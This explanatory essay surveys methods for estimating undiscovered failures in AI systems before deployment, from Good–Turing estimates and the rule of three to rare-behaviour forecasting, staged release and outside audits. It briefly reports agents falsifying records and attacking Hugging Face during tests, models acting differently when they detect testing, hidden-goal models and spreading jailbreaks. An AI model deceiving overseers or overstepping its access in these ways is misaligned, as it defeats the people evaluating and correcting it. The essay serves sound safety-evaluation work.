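Overconfidence in its tests can make a company stop testing too early. Suppose *p* starts at 10%, and the company thinks each search would find 90% of faults when it would really find half. After two searches that find nothing, the company believes the chance of a fault is about 0.1%, so it can sincerely call the risk negligible and release the system. The chance is really 2.7%, high enough to make two more searches worthwhile if they also find nothing.

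Some kinds of ignorance are no reason for delay. Barrett and colleagues drew up a register of gaps in knowledge for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI model to write its code. The decision-maker had only a rough idea of the model's internal design, but this didn't matter because the safety argument depended on the code the model produced and on physical safeguards around the robots. The decision-maker also couldn't say where the safety target, a probability of 1 in 10,000, had come from. This gap was important enough that the rules of the exercise required the company to find out, justify relying on someone who knew, or put off the decision.

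The same register has an entry for what would be lost by declining or delaying deployment. The decision depended on that loss, but the decision-maker did not understand it at all.

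## How to estimate and limit the unknown in a deployed AI system

Developers can't list failures nobody has thought of, but they can sometimes estimate how often users will meet them. The most useful clue is the number of failure types that appeared only once in testing.

### Failures seen only once

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test sessions with a coding agent, and no session shows more than one type of failure. Some types appear repeatedly, but 12 appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next session will show a new type of failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

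To see why, suppose we pick one of the 1,000 sessions at random and treat it as the last. It would have shown a new type of failure only if none of the other 999 showed that type, which is true of exactly 12 sessions. If later sessions come from the same source, about 1.2% of them should also show a type of failure that testing missed, or about 120,000 in 10 million sessions.

Alan Turing devised the estimate while trying to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good forgot the details. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to an unrecorded species. Böhme applied the estimate to automated software testing in *STADS* (2018). Dividing 1 by the estimate gives the expected number of tests before the next discovery,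 which for the coding agent is about 83 sessions.

The estimate measures how often users will meet new failures, not how many new failures exist. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, argue that developers need to know this frequency before releasing software, since ten defects behind an obscure menu would affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. The estimate overstates the risk only on average, although they say it never understates it. In their own simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples.

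The estimate also doesn't measure how bad the new failures will be. The 1.2% might consist of badly formatted answers, or it might include a deleted hospital database. The estimate also includes only failures that somebody notices. An agent that falsifies its records, as some of OpenAI's did, may be counted as a success.

### Knowing when to stop

A developer who recalculates the estimate after every testing session, and releases the system as soon as it falls below 1%, will tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for repeated checking. It gives an upper limit after every session, with a 95% chance (or whatever the developer chooses) that the true figure stays below the limit throughout testing.

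The method works like a bet. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that each session has at least a 1% chance of showing a new type of failure. Her money grows by 1% after each session without a new type and shrinks by 99% after a session with one. These odds are fair if the chance is exactly 1%. If the claim is true, she can't expect to profit, and the chance that she will ever reach $20 is at most 5%. So if she reaches $20 at any point, the developer can reject the claim with 95% confidence. If no new type appears, she will reach $20 after 302 sessions.

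One new failure would nearly ruin this gambler. Li and colleagues therefore spread the dollar over bets of many sizes that start at different times, so that failures early in testing don't count against the system forever. On records of people using coding agents, their method gave tighter limits than Good–Turing limits corrected for repeated checking, and even than those meant for a single check.

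The basic method requires someone to judge whether a failure is new. One practical rule is to call it new if the developer's existing safeguards would not have dealt with it.

### When tests find nothing

If no type of failure turns up exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but new types could still appear. A developer whose tests found no failures at all needs a different calculation, the rule of three.

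If the system fails with probability *p* on each test, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most about 0.03% of uses.

Over 10 million uses, that limit allows up to 3,000 failures. To lower it to a single failure in 10 million uses, she would need about 30 million tests without a failure. The true number could be far below the limit, or even zero, but she can't establish that from her tests. Engineers with 50 years of river records have the same problem. If an event never occurred in those years, its yearly chance could still be as high as 3/50, or 6%.

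### When use differs from the tests

The Good–Turing estimate and the rule of three both assume that people will use the system much as the testers did. Suppose that none of the 10,000 tests was a very long conversation, that such conversations make up 1% of real use, and that the system fails in 10% of them. It will fail 10,000 times in 10 million uses, more than three times the limit given by the rule of three. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had this kind of weakness.

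*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a military system that recognises targets well in clear weather but fails in fog. With chatbots and agents, the differences between test conditions and actual use can be harder to see. Some users try to break the system, and others find new uses for it because it can do more than its predecessor. Developers change its instructions and tools after the tests. The model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

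Failures may not be independent either. Once someone posts a trick that gets around a chatbot's safeguards, thousands of people can use it the same day.

More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem. Testing on requests from real users helps, although those users were writing to an older model. A method from Li and colleagues can also correct for a difference between tests and use, but only if the developer knows what the difference is.

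### Forecasting from near misses

A test that ends safely may still have come close to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use such near-failures to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so it might give a harmful answer to a request it once refused. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every request in the test, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend to a larger number of requests.

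Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer tests 1,000 requests. One in 100 has at least a 0.0045% chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.67% chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −10 and −5, so the logarithm halves when the requests become ten times rarer. If the trend continues, it will be −2.5 for the worst request in 10,000 and −1.25 for the worst in 100,000. Those requests would get harmful answers about 8% and 29% of the time. The developer could therefore expect a serious weakness that she did not find in her 1,000 tests.

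This forecast uses a straight line that relates the logarithm of the number of requests to a score, −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the elicitation probability. Statisticians have shown that the extremes of many, but not all, distributions approximately follow such a line.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

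They also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions when given one of 100,000 sets of background instructions. These forecasts were more accurate, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the tests, while companies answer billions of requests. The experiments also didn't examine how test requests differ from real ones. The method requires someone to specify in advance which behaviour to look for. It can estimate a known unknown, such as how often a model will explain how to make a particular poison, but it can't reveal a type of harm nobody has thought of.

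### Later forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on toxic messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 messages for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. A change in users' behaviour can't explain the error, because they had split the messages at random.

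A small sample can easily miss a rare and dangerous kind of message, so the trend describes only the ordinary ones. This may be why the earlier forecasts did better. A single AI model had written all the requests for each substance, so they were probably more alike.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. The training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with rare traps. A company's agents can fail in many more ways, so the same training may help much less with them.

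Other researchers make failures more common during testing and then adjust their estimates to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity. If 10% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those answers is 1,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the original, then about one in 10,000 of the original's answers is harmful. The researchers can estimate rates this low from 500 of the unsafe version's answers, whereas 500 answers from the original would probably include no harmful ones.

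The unsafe version may fail in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates can collapse if the altered model seldom produces some of the failures that matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a second model by devoting more computing time to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards failure. These methods also require researchers to specify the failure they are looking for.

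### Asking decision-makers what they don't understand

Someone who approves a release may see only the sentence "10,000 tests found no failures" and not know what it assumes. Barrett and colleagues would have her show that she can do five things with the safety argument:

- explain it in her own words
- reason from the evidence to the conclusion, in this case from 10,000 tests to a limit of 0.03%
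- predict how it would be affected by a change, such as a new group of users
- challenge it, perhaps by pointing out that none of the tests was a long conversation
- revise it, by saying what extra evidence or narrower claim would support the decision

She would have to do the same for the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the choice of that decision over the alternatives. She could rely on experts for some of it if she explained why she trusted them. She might have to defend the argument without help from AI, or find the flaw in a plausible answer that an AI had written, so that passive reading would not be enough.

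In the trial with the fictional robotics company, four people played its experts and decision-makers for 12 weeks. They began with a safety argument that Google DeepMind had published for its own use of a model. They found that the argument relied on oversight inside Google that a customer wouldn't have. They eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy an AI coding agent to whether to invest in better controls for one.

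The team also compared its argument with official guidance about dishonest employees and noticed risks it had missed, such as the AI manipulating the company's staff. Designing the tests of understanding made team members admit gaps in their knowledge of their own work.

So the method can reveal gaps, at least when people who believe in it apply it carefully. But the team did not try out its tests of understanding, and we don't know whether a decision-maker who passed them would make better decisions. The team also had no evidence yet that the new controls would work, and no second team tackled the same problem with an ordinary safety case.

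### A register of unknowns

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) argues that people throughout an organisation need to know the limits of what the organisation understands. A list of gaps in an executive's knowledge is of little use to an operator who has to decide at night whether to shut a system down. Dykstra works for RTX BBN Technologies, a US research company, and writes mainly about protecting AI agents from attackers.

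In his account, partial understanding is accountable if people state its scope and assumptions, support it with evidence others can inspect, and make someone responsible for it. They must also record what remains unknown, put the information in a form people can act on, and update it when the system changes.

Engineers might record in a register of unknowns that they tested a repair against known attacks but not against similar new ones. Each entry should have an owner and lead to action, such as more testing or a narrower release. Entries can also expire, because a gap that people accept for an hour during an emergency may be unacceptable for a year.

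A shared register might have helped OpenAI, whose staff restarted the tests in July without knowing what another team had seen in May. It would have worked only if the first team had recorded what it saw and the second had been required to read the entry.

Dykstra admits that "the register of unknowns is itself partial". It has to be, because Fine's theorem implies that people can't list their own unknown unknowns. Outsiders and people from other departments should therefore be able to add entries.

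He reports no experiment on whether registers reduce harm, but he suggests a way to test them. An auditor could change something that a safety claim depends on, for example by cutting off a source of monitoring data, and measure how long it takes anyone to notice that the claim no longer holds.

### Releasing in stages

Gradual release lets developers learn from real use while few people are exposed. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, the first 100,000 uses will produce about 10 failures, and the developer can stop the release before there are 1,000. But if it fails once in a million uses, there is a 90% chance that the first 100,000 uses will produce no failures.

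In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers an experimental drug, TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. All six became seriously ill within about 90 minutes. If the doctors had waited a few hours after the first dose, they would probably have harmed one person instead of six. Experts who reviewed the trial recommended such gaps. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, although CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. The company then said it would release such updates in stages.

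These cases are good evidence that staging limits harm when a failure appears quickly and people can stop using the product. There is much less evidence for AI. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but we can't tell from that whether the staging prevented any. Browne and Bailey propose that military AI pass a series of checks on its way to full use, but they haven't tested whether this prevents failures.

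The first users in a staged release may be unusually careful, and attackers may wait until a system is worth attacking. Developers who publish a model's parameters can't recall them. Staging has to begin inside the company, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test rather than after a release.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators from outside a company can notice gaps that its staff share, but they may have reasons not to report them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

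This is strong evidence that it matters who chooses, pays and checks an evaluator, though measuring smoke is easier than finding an unknown fault in an AI model. In a small 2025 experiment on evaluators' access to AI models, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

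Outside evaluators can also add to the problem. Irregular told Meta and Google about break-ins that the companies hadn't noticed, but the break-ins happened during Irregular's own tests.

### Imagining the failure in advance

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article. Before a project begins, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed disastrously. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, and the team then discusses them all. The exercise helps people who would hesitate to criticise a plan to mention their doubts, and writing separately stops the first speaker from steering everyone else.

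Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, but they found that people gave more reasons for an event they took as certain, not that their reasons were more accurate.

In a later experiment, Klein and two colleagues asked students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Students who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. This is useful if the students had been overconfident, but the experiment couldn't show whether they found the plan's real faults. There seems to be no good evidence that premortems make projects fail less often, but they take so little time that they are worth trying anyway.

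### Paperwork that reassures

A company that has a safety case, a register of unknowns and an outside evaluator may feel safer than it is. Barrett and colleagues call one version of this "pathological coherence", in which people make an argument coherent by leaving out awkward facts. In their own trial, the entry under this heading is "None identified". A reader can't tell from this entry whether there was nothing to find or nobody looked hard enough.

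The British military had most of these protections for its Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Engineers had recently finished a safety case for the aircraft, and an outside company had advised on it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, so the military had a list of things it didn't know, but it kept flying the aircraft.

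This is a serious objection to treating a register as proof of caution. It is weaker when the register's entries have consequences that the company can't waive under pressure, such as stopping the release while a certain kind of hazard is unresolved.

Developers can estimate how much their tests miss by planting faults without telling the testers. If the testers find 12 of 20 planted faults, they probably miss about 40% of faults like those. They may miss a larger share of the real faults, which can include kinds nobody thought to plant.
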